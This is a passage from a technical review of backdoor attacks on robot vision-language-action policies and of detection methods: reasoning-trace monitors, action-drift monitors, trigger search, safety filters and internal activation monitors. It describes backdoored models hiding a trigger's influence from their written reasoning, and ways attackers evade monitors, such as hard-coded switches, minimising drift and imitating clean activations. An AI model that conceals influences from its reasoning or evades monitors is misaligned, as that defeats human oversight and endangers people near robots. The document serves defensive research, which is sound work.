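Tests on reasoning VLAs without backdoors also suggest that many tasks don't need the reasoning text. When Trinh, Akhtar and Azam gave DeepThinkVLA noisy images, it did only 1.5 percentage points better with its trace than with an empty one, a difference that could be chance. The comparison is imperfect because the model hadn't trained with empty traces. *DeepThinkVLA* (2025), the paper that introduced the model, reports that when the policy had learned to reason only from examples, it lost 32.0 points when the effects of its actions changed,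 compared with 31.6 for a policy without reasoning. The developers then used reinforcement learning to tie the reasoning to task success, but Karnik and colleagues still found no clear benefit from correcting the reasoning.

Other robot tasks do seem to need the written reasoning. *Training Strategies for Efficient Embodied Reasoning* (2025) gives examples with unfamiliar motions and objects in which a policy tended to fail when its reasoning was flawed. Tasks about spatial relations showed no such effect. The paper attributes this to the many training instructions containing "left" and "right", which had taught those concepts even to policies that write no reasoning.

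If that explanation is right, the necessity argument is weaker for backdoors in particular. Training on many examples of a behaviour can make written reasoning unnecessary for it, and attackers plant a behaviour by supplying such examples. A robot could therefore learn to pursue a goal without the written reasoning it would normally need.

### Necessary reasoning that leaves out the influence

Bürger and colleagues question the necessity argument even for tasks that require written reasoning. They point out that a model may need to reason to reach its answer but not need to reason about the influence a monitor is looking for. They distinguish four levels of necessity. The robot examples in the table are hypothetical, and the last column describes tests on language models.

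| What needs written reasoning | Robot example | Monitoring on text tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Possibly nothing | The gripper opens when a red dot appears | Failures found |
| The answer, but not necessarily the influence | The robot works out which drawer holds a bottle, then drops the bottle when it sees the trigger | Failures found |
| The influence, which may only tilt the reasoning | The trigger makes the robot favour the wrong one of two bottles | Failures found |
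| The influence, over many consecutive steps | The robot works out how to hide an object in an unfamiliar building | Expected to work, not tested in this study |

In their main experiment, an 8-billion-parameter language model called Qwen3-8B chose among ten thyroid diagnoses from a patient's record. Bürger and colleagues removed one fact from the record, such as the patient's sex, and measured how often the model still reached the correct diagnosis. From this they calculated the smallest share of correct answers that the fact must have influenced:

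$$R = \frac{p_{\text{with}} - p_{\text{without}}}{p_{\text{with}}}.$$

For example, if the model is right 50% of the time with the fact and 40% without it, then $R$ is 0.2, so the fact influenced at least a fifth of the correct answers. If the reasoning cites the fact as an influence in fewer than a fifth of those answers, it has left something out.

The researchers then kept only the cases where the model had less than a 1% chance of giving the correct diagnosis without written reasoning. The patient's sex influenced at least 19% of the correct answers, and an entry called "query on thyroxine" influenced at least 24%. The model almost never cited either as a reason in its traces.

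The fact might have influenced the answer without going through the written reasoning, so the team tested this. They let the model reason without the fact until it had settled on an answer, then added the fact and asked for the answer again. Adding the fact this late produced only about 7% of the full effect for the patient's sex and 14% for the thyroxine entry. Most of the influence therefore seems to have passed through the written reasoning without being named there.

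A trigger could work in the same way. It might make a robot slightly more likely to write that the left-hand bottle is the correct one, without mentioning the trigger. The traces would differ statistically, so the distance $d$ would be above zero, but no single trace would look suspicious.

The study tested models of at most 31 billion parameters on medical and sports questions, and none of the models had planted behaviour. Its calculation also assumes that a fact with a clear effect on the answers is important enough that the reasoning should mention it. The study shows that necessary reasoning can leave out a real influence, but it doesn't measure how often a backdoored robot's reasoning would do so.

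### When the model mentions its trigger

A backdoored model may also reveal its trigger when it doesn't need to, which Korbak and colleagues call a *propensity* to think out loud. Chua, Betley and colleagues report in *Thought Crime* (2025) that backdoored reasoning models can sometimes describe their own triggers. In *BEAT*, the closest example on a robot task, simulated household agents cited a "KNIFE law" when they saw the knife.

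Such admissions could make a trace monitor useful even if the behaviour doesn't require reasoning. If a backdoored robot cited an invented rule in 30% of triggered rollouts and never otherwise, a monitor that recognised the rule would catch those rollouts with no false alarms. *BEAT* doesn't test a trace monitor, so its example shows that an admission can happen but not how often a monitor would catch one.

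An attacker who writes the training traces can influence how often this happens. The format of the trace matters too. A household planner chooses one high-level step at a time and has room to explain it. DeepThinkVLA's short traces list the objects in view and the next movement, but rarely give a reason for the movement. If such a policy wrote "the knife is on the counter", that could be a sign of the trigger or an ordinary description of a kitchen.

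## Detecting backdoors from the robot's actions

An *action monitor* checks a robot's actions or their effects without reading its reasoning. This is useful because a trigger can bypass the reasoning trace but can't do harm without changing what the robot does. An action monitor also works on policies that write no text, and in principle it works whatever the trigger is, whether a red mug or a patch of stones underfoot.

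The limit on trace monitors also applies to action monitors. If a backdoor reliably changes the robot's movements, the distance between triggered and trigger-free behaviour is large, so good detection is possible. But the defender needs a standard for judging whether an action is wrong. Moving a box to the right is an ordinary movement for an arm, and it is wrong only if the instruction asked for something else, such as a task involving soup.

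BehaviorGuard, PolicyGuard and Plan2Cleanse each use a different standard. Researchers have tested all three on backdoored policies, but only in video games and simulations. Engineers have run speed limits and collision filters on real robots, but no test of them described here used a backdoored policy.

### Drift in the action probabilities

BehaviorGuard, by Yu and colleagues, monitors the probability that a policy gives to each of its $K$ possible actions. The defender first records the mean $\mu_k$ and standard deviation $\sigma_k$ of each probability in clean runs. At step $t$, it works out how many standard deviations each current probability $p_{t,k}$ lies from its mean, and the *drift score* is half the sum of the squares:

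$$z_{t,k} = \frac{p_{t,k}-\mu_k}{\sigma_k}, \qquad \text{BDS}_t = \frac{z_{t,1}^2 + z_{t,2}^2 + \dots + z_{t,K}^2}{2}.$$

In practice, a tiny constant added to $\sigma_k$ prevents division by zero. Suppose "stop" has an average probability of 10% in clean runs, with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. If a trigger raises it to 90%, that action alone adds $\tfrac{1}{2} \times 8^2 = 32$ to the score. A rise to 20% would add only 0.5.

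BehaviorGuard judges a whole run by combining the average drift with the share of steps whose scores would be rare in clean runs. It flags the run if the result exceeds the 95th percentile for clean runs, so it wrongly flags about one clean run in 20.

BehaviorGuard can also intervene during a run. It flags any step whose drift score is above the 95th percentile for clean steps. After five flagged steps in a row, it starts to intervene, each time with a 50% chance of replacing the policy's action with a *reference action*, the most common action at that time step in clean runs.

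The table shows average game scores and, for the simulated contests, win rates.

| Task | No trigger | Trigger | Trigger, with BehaviorGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 445.3 | 33.1 | 517.8 |
| Space Invaders | 722.2 | 114.1 | 783.2 |
| Seaquest | 1662.8 | 141.2 | 1656.1 |
| Pong | 16.9 | 2.1 | 18.2 |
| Sumo | 33.0% | 15.9% | 36.6% |
| Race between four-legged bodies | 49.9% | 18.8% | 49.7% |

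In the simulated contests, a version of BehaviorGuard that also tracks how quickly the drift changes detected 88% to 92% of triggered runs, with a false alarm rate of 1%. Calibrating BehaviorGuard and running it for 1,000 Atari episodes took 35 minutes, while SHINE, a rival defence that reconstructs the trigger and retrains the policy, took 6.75 hours. BehaviorGuard recovered all of the performance lost to an attack that keeps its altered rewards within normal bounds, while SHINE recovered 72%.

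The Breakout result is odd. The guarded policy scored higher with the trigger than the unguarded one did without it, even though BehaviorGuard picks its reference actions without using the screen image. Yu and colleagues attribute such gains to "regularization effects" but don't test that explanation.

### Whether a backdoored policy drifts without its trigger

Yu and colleagues also make the stronger claim that a backdoored policy must distort its action probabilities even when no trigger is present, because otherwise the backdoor would not activate reliably. The drift scores of backdoored policies were more spread out than those of clean policies in Breakout, but more tightly clustered in sumo. A defender would therefore have to know which pattern is suspicious for each kind of task.

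They observed this drift in trained policies, but a backdoored policy doesn't have to show it. The definition of a backdoor allows a policy to match a clean one exactly on every trigger-free input, and such a policy would show no drift. Guo and Huang (2026) built backdoors like this in *PolicyGuard*, using a program that runs a clean policy and switches to a second, failing policy if it detects the trigger. A buyer who reads the code could find the switch, but one who can only observe the robot's behaviour could not find it until the trigger appeared.

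A backdoor trained into a single network will probably cause some drift, because the network has to learn two behaviours. But the drift may not exceed the normal variation between clean policies. Yu and colleagues leave attackers who deliberately minimise drift to future work.

The source of the clean runs also matters. If the defender records the suspect policy without the trigger, any permanent distortion becomes part of the baseline and can't show up as drift. If the runs come from a different policy that is known to be clean, the defender could use that policy instead. In either case, BehaviorGuard can still catch a sudden change when the trigger appears, which is its more useful function.

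### Why a robot arm is harder to guard than a video game

BehaviorGuard's averages don't depend on the situation. Suppose a policy gives "open the gripper" a probability near 1 in a tenth of its steps and near 0 in the rest. The mean is 0.1 and the standard deviation is 0.3, so a release adds $\tfrac{1}{2} \times 3^2 = 4.5$ to the drift score whether it is a correct one over the basket or a planted one over the floor. The five-step wait might separate the two if normal releases are brief, but DropVLA's gripper typically opened within three to five steps of the trigger, so the object could be falling before BehaviorGuard intervened.

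The reference actions depend only on the time step. At step 40 of a clean run, an arm may usually be closing its gripper around a can. If the can is ten centimetres further away, the same action makes the gripper close on nothing. A badly timed move in Breakout loses a life at worst, but a robot that makes one near a person could cause an injury that the backdoor would not have caused. Holding still would often be a safer replacement.

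The drift score also requires a list of separate actions, but most robot arms are controlled with continuous values. Yu and colleagues list continuous-action policies as future work, even though the simulated bodies in their contests have continuous controls.

### Unfamiliar histories

PolicyGuard considers more of the situation by comparing the robot's recent history with histories from normal runs. The defender runs the suspect policy for 20,000 episodes in an environment known to have no triggers. A recurrent neural network compresses the observations and actions up to each step into a list of numbers, $h$. A *Gaussian process*, a statistical model that gives an uncertainty with each prediction, then learns to predict the final reward from these lists.

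PolicyGuard uses only the uncertainty, which is low for histories like those in the training data and high for unfamiliar ones. The model measures the similarity between a history $h$ and a reference point $z$ as

$$k(h,z) = \exp\!\left(-\frac{\lVert h-z\rVert^2}{2\gamma^2}\right),$$

where $\gamma$ sets the scale of distance. In a simplified case with one noise-free reference point, the uncertainty is $1 - k(h,z)^2$. A history half a $\gamma$ away has an uncertainty of 0.22, and one two $\gamma$ away has an uncertainty of 0.98. The full model uses many reference points.

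The model takes complete episodes as input, but a monitor has to evaluate each step before the episode ends. PolicyGuard therefore appends the endings of recorded normal episodes to the history so far, calculates the uncertainty at the current step for each combination, and averages the middle half of the results.

Guo and Huang measured performance by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen triggered step scores higher than a randomly chosen normal one (0.5 is guessing). The average was 0.856 for patches added to the screen in three Atari games and 0.859 for triggers made of an opponent's movements in four simulated contests. For the backdoors with a hard-coded switch, the averages were 0.868 and 0.878, while several older defences fell to about 0.5. The switch leaves no sign before the trigger appears, but the behaviour afterwards still looks unfamiliar.

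These scores would still mean many false alarms on a robot. Against the Q-Incept attack in Pong, PolicyGuard caught 75.3% of triggered steps and raised false alarms on 10.1% of normal ones. At that rate, a robot that makes ten decisions a second would get about one false alarm every second. The timing is more encouraging, because the triggered test steps all came from the first four after activation, and the policies usually needed at least seven bad steps to fail in Atari and ten in the contests. PolicyGuard only detects attacks, so another system would have to decide what the robot does next.

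It is also unclear how much of this detection depends on the actions. The history includes observations, so a strange patch or an opponent's odd movement could raise the uncertainty even if the policy responded normally. Showing the trigger to a clean policy would help settle this. If PolicyGuard still raised an alarm, it would be responding partly to unusual inputs, and a harmless new object on the table might also cause a false alarm.

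According to a theorem in the paper, triggered steps have higher expected uncertainty than normal ones. But the theorem assumes that triggered histories lie further from the reference points than normal ones do, which is most of what a defender would want proved.

Guo and Huang also tested an attacker who chooses bad actions close enough to normal ones to keep the uncertainty low. In two contests, the backdoor failed when 40% or less of the training data was poisoned. With more poisoned data, the backdoor worked better, but ordinary performance dropped and the uncertainty rose well above normal. This attacker had to make a simulated body lose a contest, which takes many bad steps. An attacker who only wants a robot arm to let go slightly early may need much less unusual behaviour.

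### Searching for a trigger

Plan2Cleanse, by Chen and colleagues, searches for triggers before an attacker uses one. It treats the search as a game in a simulator, where the searcher chooses an opponent's moves or the position of a patch and scores well when the suspect policy performs badly.

The method is *Monte Carlo tree search*, which builds a tree of possible move sequences. It tries a move, simulates what follows, records how much reward the policy lost, and concentrates later attempts on the branches where the policy lost the most. Because a simulated body can move in infinitely many ways, the search sometimes samples a new move and otherwise samples one close to the best so far. It then replays the most damaging sequences to check that they reliably cause the failure.

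The table shows the share of searches that found at least one working trigger within 1,000 simulated episodes. PolicyCleanse is an earlier method that trains a second policy to provoke the failure.

| Simulated task | Random search | PolicyCleanse | Plan2Cleanse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race between humanoid bodies | 3.0% | 60.9% | 99.7% |
| Race between four-legged bodies | 58.6% | 59.5% | 94.6% |
| Mobile-phone network, backdoor that rarely activates | 1.5% | 12.1% | 73.5% |

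The same procedure found no triggers in clean policies, which suggests that it doesn't simply report any way of beating a policy.

Plan2Cleanse can also repair behaviour during a run. When an opponent's move resembles part of a known trigger, the method simulates 500 short futures from the present state, with small variations on the policy's actions, and executes the first action of the best one. In the humanoid race, this raised the win rate under the trigger from 34.7% to 53.3%. A clean policy won 47.0%, so part of the gain probably comes from looking ahead, which would help a clean policy too. In the four-legged race, Plan2Cleanse reached 31.3%, below the 40.3% that PolicyCleanse achieved by retraining the policy.

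Replanning each action in the races takes about 2,000 simulated steps. In the much simpler phone-network simulator, 50 steps took 26 milliseconds. A robot arm would need a simulator fast and accurate enough to replan while the arm is moving.

The search can only find triggers that the simulator can represent and that the defender has included among the possible moves. For example, a search over an opponent's movements can't find a trigger that is a red mug. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the search can miss rare triggers even within its range. The search can also miss harm that doesn't reduce the reward, unless the defender writes a separate rule for it.

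Searching inside the Daze attack's malicious simulator would probably find nothing, so the defender also needs a trustworthy simulator from another source.

### Speed limits and stopping distances

Physical limits do not require a record of normal behaviour. A cap on speed applies to every command, whether the policy that issued it is clean, faulty or backdoored.

Parma, Tonola and colleagues (2026), in *Embedding ISO 10218 Safety Compliance in Robots via Control Barrier Functions*, describe two kinds of limit in the industrial standard ISO 10218. *Power and force limiting* restricts how hard a robot can hit someone. *Speed and separation monitoring* slows the robot so that it can stop before it reaches a person. *Adaptive PD Gains for Energy-Conscious Control in Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (2026) explains that the standard now incorporates ISO/TS 15066, an earlier specification that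 sets maximum speed, force, pressure and energy for contact with each part of the body. *Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (2026), a review of such limits, notes that in practice researchers often cap a robot's energy without stating the threshold.

The classical rule for speed and separation, rearranged from the version that Parma and colleagues give, requires the distance $d$ between robot and person to satisfy

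$$d \ge C + v_h\left(T + \frac{v}{a}\right) + vT + \frac{v^2}{2a}.$$

Here $v$ is the robot's speed towards the person, $v_h$ is the person's speed towards the robot, $T$ is the robot's reaction time, $a$ is its braking deceleration and $C$ is a safety margin. The right-hand side adds the margin, the distance the person covers before the robot stops, and the distance the robot covers while reacting and braking. With the paper's values (a margin of 0.25 m, a walking speed of 1.6 m/s, a reaction time of 0.15 s and a deceleration of 2.5 m/s²), the robot may approach at about 1 m/s when it is 1.5 metres away and 0.56 m/s at one metre, and it must stand still at 0.49 metres.

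Nothing in the formula refers to the policy, so a backdoor in the policy can't change the limit. This assumes the attacker hasn't also tampered with the sensors or the software that enforces the limit.

Such limits can greatly reduce how much work a robot gets done. In a simulated pick-and-place job lasting 15,000 seconds, an arm that followed the classical rule completed 41 laps. A controller that predicts the closest approach and lets the arm move around the person completed 994 laps, but it strayed far from the planned path. A second version cut the average path error by 63% in simulation and by about half on a real UR10e arm.

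In *Learning-augmented robotic automation for real-world manufacturing*, Kim, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) used similar limits on a factory line where learned controllers inserted and soldered motor cables. The robot slowed when anything entered an outer zone and stopped when anything entered an inner one. It made 108 motors in 5 hours and 10 minutes with no fence around it, while workers came and went with parts. The safety monitor was separate from the task controllers, but it used a neural network to interpret laser scans, so a buyer would have to trust the supplier of that network as well.

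### Filters that keep the arm away from objects

A *safety filter* adjusts a policy's commands just before the robot executes them. Many filters use a *control barrier function*, a quantity $h$ that is positive when the robot is safe and zero at the edge of danger. The filter requires

$$\dot h \ge -\alpha h,$$

where $\dot h$ is the rate at which $h$ changes and $\alpha$ sets how cautious the filter is. Suppose $h$ is the distance to a glass and $\alpha$ is 10 per second. The hand may then approach at up to 1 m/s from ten centimetres away and 10 cm/s from one centimetre, and it may not move any closer once it reaches the glass. Among the commands that meet the condition, the filter picks the one closest to what the policy asked for. *Your Model Already Knows* (2026) calls the approach "minimally invasive" for this reason.

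*VLPSA* (Wilkinson, Fourney and colleagues, 2026) presents a filter that covers the whole arm and anything it is holding. *Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards* (Agarwal, 2026) presents a filter that protects one hazard, such as a bottle, and follows it as it moves. Both papers test their filters on π0.5.

| Test | Measure | No filter | Filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wilkinson and colleagues, simulation | No collision | 23.1% | 91.2% |
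| Wilkinson and colleagues, simulation | Task completed | 49.1% | 55.5% |
| Agarwal, simulation | Hazard disturbed | 65.6% | 27.3% |
| Agarwal, simulation | Task completed | 62.9% | 61.4% |
| Agarwal, real SO-101 arm | Hazard touched | 11 of 16 runs | 3 of 16 runs |
| Agarwal, real SO-101 arm | Task completed | 13 of 16 runs | 11 of 16 runs |

Wilkinson and colleagues also ran their filter on a real Franka arm, which moved a banana to a bowl while a person and a ball repeatedly got in the way. They report these runs as demonstrations, without success rates.

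The policies in these tests collided because they were clumsy. A filter should also stop a collision that an attacker planted, since it checks where the arm is going regardless of the reason. But it depends on an accurate model of the scene, and in six of 624 simulated runs, Agarwal's system protected the wrong object.

A filter's fallback when it can't find a safe command matters more if the policy may be hostile. Agarwal's filter executes the policy's original command, which would give a backdoored policy control just when the filter has found no safe alternative. The second controller by Parma and colleagues brakes as hard as the arm allows, which is the better default for a policy that may be backdoored.

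Even a perfect collision filter would not stop many planted behaviours, because they involve no collision. Suppose a backdoored arm is told to put soup in the basket, but a trigger makes it take the cream cheese instead, and a glass is in the way. Agarwal's filter would steer the arm around the glass, and the arm would still put the cream cheese in the basket. A reasoning-action consistency check could catch the swap if soup were still the target in the reasoning trace.

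The filter by Wilkinson and colleagues might do better here. In their hardware tests, the arm could touch only the objects the task named, so the filter would treat the cream cheese as an obstacle. It would probably also have blocked the toxic-box attack, in which the arm moved a box the instruction never mentioned. But if the instruction is to put the sugar in the cup and the salt in the pot, the arm may touch all four, so a backdoor could swap the sugar and the salt without breaking the filter's rule.

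Both filters also change only how the arm moves, not when the gripper opens. If DropVLA's trigger appeared while the arm was holding a glass well clear of every obstacle, the arm would still drop the glass.

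## Detecting backdoors inside the network

An *internal monitor* checks a policy's activations, the numbers that the neurons in its network compute while turning an observation into an action. It works on policies that write no text, and it can raise an alarm before the arm moves. It needs direct access to the network, so it suits an owner who runs an open model on their own computer better than one who sends camera images to another company's server.

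A monitor of the network's activations has at least as much evidence as a monitor of the trace or the actions. The network produces both from its activations, so a trigger can't change either without changing the activations too. But harmless things, such as a new mug on the table or an unfamiliar task, also change the activations, and the monitor has to distinguish these changes from the ones a trigger causes.

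### Counting unusual neurons

In 2024, Vyas and colleagues built an early detector of this kind for an agent in the lava grid world that Ashcraft and Karra had used. The trigger was again a cross of lava. In 1,000 episodes without the trigger, the backdoored agent and a clean one both succeeded about 95% of the time. But some neurons in the backdoored agent's network responded very differently to the cross than to the goal.

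The detector learns only from clean episodes. It records the activations of 64 neurons over 10,000 episodes and sets a normal range for each neuron, for example from the 2nd to the 98th percentile. With that range, each neuron gives an out-of-range reading about 4% of the time in clean episodes, so a single one is weak evidence of a trigger. The detector therefore counts the out-of-range readings and flags the episode if there are too many. The best version flagged 92% of triggered episodes and 3% of clean ones.

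That version was the best of nine sets of ranges, each tried with 80 thresholds, and a defender would need triggered episodes to identify it. The choice probably mattered little, because most of the nine had an AUROC above 0.95. A bigger limitation is that the team tested only one backdoored agent on one kind of task. The range of normal activations is much wider for a robot that sees different rooms and follows different instructions.

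### Erasing the trigger from the image

A VLA divides each camera image into patches and turns each patch into a list of numbers, called an image token. A monitor can therefore identify which part of the image caused an unusual activation and remove that part.

*When Attention Betrays* (Li, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes a defence called Bera. It looks for tokens that are far from those in successful clean runs and that also draw strong attention in the network's later layers. It masks the corresponding image patches, redraws the image with a decoder and gives the result to the policy. On physical robots, with a checkerboard as the trigger, Bera cut the average attack success rate from 93.3% to 5.0% for OpenVLA and to 8.3% for another model, DexGraspVLA. The robot sometimes failed its task even when Bera stopped the attack. With Bera running, DexGraspVLA completed 74.2% of triggered trials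 and 85.8% of trigger-free ones. Bera was also less effective against a red bottle cap, which looked more natural in the scene than a checkerboard.

Fu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *TrustVLA*, published a more elaborate defence in July 2026. For each image token at each layer, TrustVLA applies the model's final output layer, as if the model were about to write a word at that point. This gives every word in the vocabulary a positive amount of "evidence". If $E$ is the total evidence and $V$ is the number of words, the token's uncertainty is

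$$u = \frac{V}{E + 2V}.$$

In a normal scene, uncertainty varies from patch to patch. In the backdoored models the team studied, the trigger made it nearly uniform. The trigger may do this by adding a large, equal amount of evidence to every token. Suppose two patches have evidence $V$ and $3V$, so that their uncertainties are 0.33 and 0.20. If a trigger adds $20V$ to both, the uncertainties fall to 0.043 and 0.040, which are nearly equal.

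TrustVLA then works as follows:

1. It computes a score that rises when uncertainty collapses, when evidence builds up in the later layers, and when uncertainty is unusually uneven in the first layer. It raises an alarm if the score exceeds a threshold set on clean rollouts.
2. After an alarm, it picks out tokens that get more attention in the late layers than in the network as a whole. It masks small regions around them, up to 16 of the 256 tokens, and recomputes the score each time. A region is a suspect only if masking it brings the score back to normal.
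3. It *inpaints* the chosen region, which means filling it in to match its surroundings, and passes the repaired image to the policy. If no region qualifies, the system reports a failure so that the robot can stop.

The masking test is needed because strong attention to a region does not reliably indicate a trigger. A clean policy also attends strongly to the bowl it is about to pick up. In a separate test on triggered rollouts, choosing regions by attention alone gave an average success rate of 74.0%, compared with 88.4% for the full method.

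TrustVLA reduced BadVLA's average attack success rate on LIBERO from 100% to 7.0%. This rate is the drop in task success when the trigger is present, relative to trigger-free success. It was 0.6% on the Spatial suite and between 8.5% and 9.5% on the other three. TrustVLA flagged 1,989 of 2,000 triggered rollouts and none of 2,000 clean ones, and trigger-free success hardly changed. Against INFUSE, the attack built to survive fine-tuning, TrustVLA reduced the average rate to 2.2%. Most of the remaining failures against BadVLA occurred because TrustVLA misjudged where the trigger was. When Fu and colleagues supplied the trigger's true position, success in triggered rollouts rose from 90.2% to 96.1%.

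They also tested a real arm running π0.5 with a BadVLA backdoor and a purple block as the trigger.

| Task | No trigger | Trigger | Trigger, with TrustVLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Put strawberries in a bowl | 17 of 30 | 1 of 30 | 15 of 30 |
| Stack blocks on a plate | 28 of 30 | 1 of 30 | 24 of 30 |

TrustVLA is also fast. In clean simulated rollouts, the policy took about 105 milliseconds per query, and TrustVLA added 6 to 21. The attention-based image filter that Zhang and colleagues used on factory arms had a similarly small effect on speed. An arm running on a small onboard computer completed 29 work cycles in ten minutes with the filter and 32 without it.

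A defence like TrustVLA needs the trigger to leave a recognisable mark inside the network. When Fu and colleagues trained the backdoor to imitate clean activations, TrustVLA still caught all 50 triggered rollouts in each of two small tests. They limit their claims to compact visual triggers and exclude attackers who can both imitate clean activations and prevent localisation. Zhang and colleagues warn more generally that monitors of internal representations can miss a trigger that hardly stands out in them.

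### Predicting normal activity

*TMT*, published in October 2026, describes a detector that does not depend on a trigger leaving a particular mark. It learns normal activity from clean rollouts of the suspect policy. One branch models the tokens entering the main part of the network, and the other models how they change from layer to layer.

Let $X$ be the tokens for the current query, $N$ tokens of $d$ numbers each, and let $c$ be the average token from the previous query. In training, the software mixes $X$ with random noise, and a small network $f$ learns to predict the noise minus $X$. At run time it adds no noise. Since the noise averages zero, the right prediction is then simply $-X$. The token score measures how far $f$ is from that answer:

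$$s_{\text{token}} = \frac{\lVert X + f(X, c) \rVert^2}{Nd}.$$

This is the average squared error per number. If one entry of $X$ is 2 and $f$ predicts −1.9, that entry contributes 0.01. If the tokens are unfamiliar and $f$ predicts −1.2, it contributes 0.64.

For the other branch, let $H_\ell$ be the tokens at layer $\ell$. The change to the next layer is $\Delta_\ell = (H_{\ell+1} - H_\ell)/\sigma_\ell$, where $\sigma_\ell$ is the typical size of a change at that layer. A second network, $g$, learns to predict this change from $H_\ell$. The score averages the error over the $K$ tokens with the worst predictions:

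$$s_{\text{change}} = \frac{1}{Kd} \sum_{i \,\in\, \text{worst } K} \lVert g(H_\ell)_i - \Delta_{\ell,i} \rVert^2.$$

A trigger may disturb only a few tokens, so averaging over all tokens could hide the effect. TMT raises an alarm when either score exceeds its own threshold.

The second branch monitors only one pair of adjacent layers. To choose the pair, the owner runs the policy on familiar tasks until the token branch flags a suspicious rollout. If the changes between layers also look abnormal, TMT picks the pair with the largest deviation and monitors it from then on. Nobody has to label the rollout as an attack, but in practice a trigger has to appear during a familiar task before TMT can choose the pair. The results below therefore describe a robot whose monitor has already detected the backdoor once.

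### Eleven detectors on unfamiliar tasks

*TMT* compared its detector with ten others on backdoored versions of OpenVLA-OFT, a faster variant of OpenVLA. It fitted every detector to clean rollouts of three LIBERO-Long tasks and tested them on other tasks from the same suite. The BadVLA attack makes the robot fail, GoBA makes it move a toxic box, and DropVLA makes it open its gripper. Each table cell gives the detection rate followed by the false alarm rate, in per cent.

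| Detector | What it looks for | BadVLA | GoBA | DropVLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STRIP | Unusual predictions when the image is disturbed | 22.57 / 0 | 4.00 / 0 | 0.80 / 2.00 |
| TeCo | Uneven sensitivity to different image corruptions | 0.57 / 7.71 | 5.71 / 0.86 | 6.00 / 1.60 |
| DeDe | Inputs that a decoder reconstructs badly | 0.57 / 3.43 | 2.00 / 6.86 | 0 / 0 |
| DUP-MS | Unusual statistics of internal representations | 0 / 0.29 | 4.86 / 0 | 1.60 / 2.00 |
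| TrustVLA | Abnormal uncertainty across tokens and layers | 100 / 0.57 | 18.00 / 50.86 | 0.40 / 0.40 |
| Deep SVDD | Representations far from the normal centre | 0 / 43.71 | 42.86 / 42.86 | 20.00 / 16.80 |
| RND | Unfamiliar robot states | 1.43 / 8.57 | 0.57 / 37.43 | 16.80 / 30.40 |
| ReDiffuser | Low confidence, by a variant of RND | 100 / 4.00 | 15.14 / 0.29 | 22.80 / 0 |
| LogpZO | Improbable images and robot states | 0 / 2.86 | 0.29 / 41.43 | 10.00 / 40.00 |
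| FIPER | Unfamiliar representations with uncertain actions | 0 / 1.71 | 5.14 / 1.14 | 26.00 / 0 |
| TMT | Abnormal tokens or changes between layers | 100 / 0.57 | 83.43 / 8.57 | 73.60 / 0 |

TMT has the highest detection rate for each attack, tied with TrustVLA and ReDiffuser on BadVLA. A triggered rollout counts as detected if an alarm sounds at any point, even before the trigger appears, so a detection rate means little without the false alarm rate. On GoBA, for example, Deep SVDD flagged exactly three sevenths of the rollouts both with and without the trigger. This would happen if it flagged every rollout of three of the seven test tasks and none of the others, in which case it would be detecting unfamiliar tasks rather than the trigger.

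The five detectors from Deep SVDD to FIPER come from research on anomalies and robot failures, and they flag departures from normal execution. This approach suits BadVLA, although only ReDiffuser caught it here. *TMT* suggests that GoBA is harder to detect because each of its movements, taken alone, could belong to a normal task.

Most of these detectors do much better when they have seen every task in advance. The table shows the GoBA results in the same format.

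| Detector | Familiar tasks | Unfamiliar tasks |
|---|---|---|
| LogpZO | 99.6 / 11.6 | 0.29 / 41.43 |
| RND | 85.8 / 3.4 | 0.57 / 37.43 |
| FIPER | 69.6 / 3.8 | 5.14 / 1.14 |
| TrustVLA | 18.6 / 22.2 | 18.00 / 50.86 |
| TMT | 95.4 / 0.6 | 83.43 / 8.57 |

A factory robot that repeats the same few jobs could therefore use a simpler detector. A household robot has a much greater need for a detector that works on new tasks, and TMT's ability to do so comes almost entirely from its layer-change branch. On unfamiliar tasks, the token branch alone caught 0.57% of GoBA rollouts, while the layer-change branch alone caught 83.43%. The layer-change branch relies on data from an earlier incident to identify which layers to monitor, and without that data TMT would have missed nearly all of these rollouts.

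Some of the low detection rates are due more to a poor threshold than to a lack of information in the scores. STRIP's scores separated GoBA rollouts from normal ones well (an AUROC of 0.94), but its threshold was so high that it caught only 4% of the GoBA rollouts. On BadVLA, FIPER and DUP-MS had AUROCs of almost zero, meaning nearly every triggered rollout scored *lower* than the normal ones. An alarm for unusually low scores would have caught them, but a defender who had never seen the attack would have had no reason to set one.

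The paper calls this comparison post hoc, which usually means the team settled the analysis after seeing results. The same team designed TMT and adapted the other detectors, several of which other researchers had built for image classifiers or language models. A different team might have got better results from those detectors. TMT's lead over the best of them was also much smaller when the team planted GoBA in two other models. On π0.5, TMT caught 87.67% with no false alarms, and FIPER caught 86.67% with a false alarm rate of 8%. On VLA-Adapter, TMT caught 83.33% and ReDiffuser 79.67%, both with false alarm rates below 1.5%.

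### Why TrustVLA misses the toxic box

In this comparison, TrustVLA caught every BadVLA rollout but only 18% of GoBA rollouts, and it also flagged 50.86% of the GoBA policy's normal rollouts. GoBA's trigger, the toxic box, is a compact, visible object, which is the kind of trigger TrustVLA is meant to handle.

The most likely explanation for the missed attacks is how each backdoor was trained into the policy. BadVLA's training pushes the representations of triggered and clean images apart, which makes triggered images easy for a monitor of internal representations to detect. *BadVLA* reports that the cosine similarity between the two (1 means that they point the same way) fell from 0.98 to 0.21. The demonstrations that Zhou and colleagues added for GoBA don't directly reward the network for separating the two kinds of image. The policy treats the box as one more object to pick up. It also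 needs to see the box clearly to grasp it, so it probably keeps the contrast between patches that a BadVLA trigger removes.

The results on familiar tasks support this explanation. Giving TrustVLA access to every task cut its false alarm rate on GoBA from 50.86% to 22.2%, but its detection rate stayed at about 18%. Unfamiliar tasks can therefore explain many of the false alarms but not the misses. They don't fully explain the false alarms either, because TrustVLA flagged only 0.57% of normal rollouts when it monitored the BadVLA policy on unfamiliar tasks.

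As with PolicyGuard, some of TMT's alarms on GoBA may be caused by an unfamiliar object in the scene rather than by the backdoor. Testing TMT with a harmless new object on the table would help distinguish these causes. Fu and colleagues ran a small test of this kind on TrustVLA, using a white or grey patch that wasn't the trigger. The patch caused no alarms in 40 rollouts.

### A test on a real arm

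*TMT* also planted GoBA in a π0.5 policy for a real WidowX arm. In one of four pick-and-place tasks, the arm should put a carrot in a pot, but when an eggplant is on the table, it picks up a knife instead and moves it to the middle of the workspace. *TMT* fitted the detectors to two of the tasks and tested them on the other two, with 30 rollouts per evaluation task.

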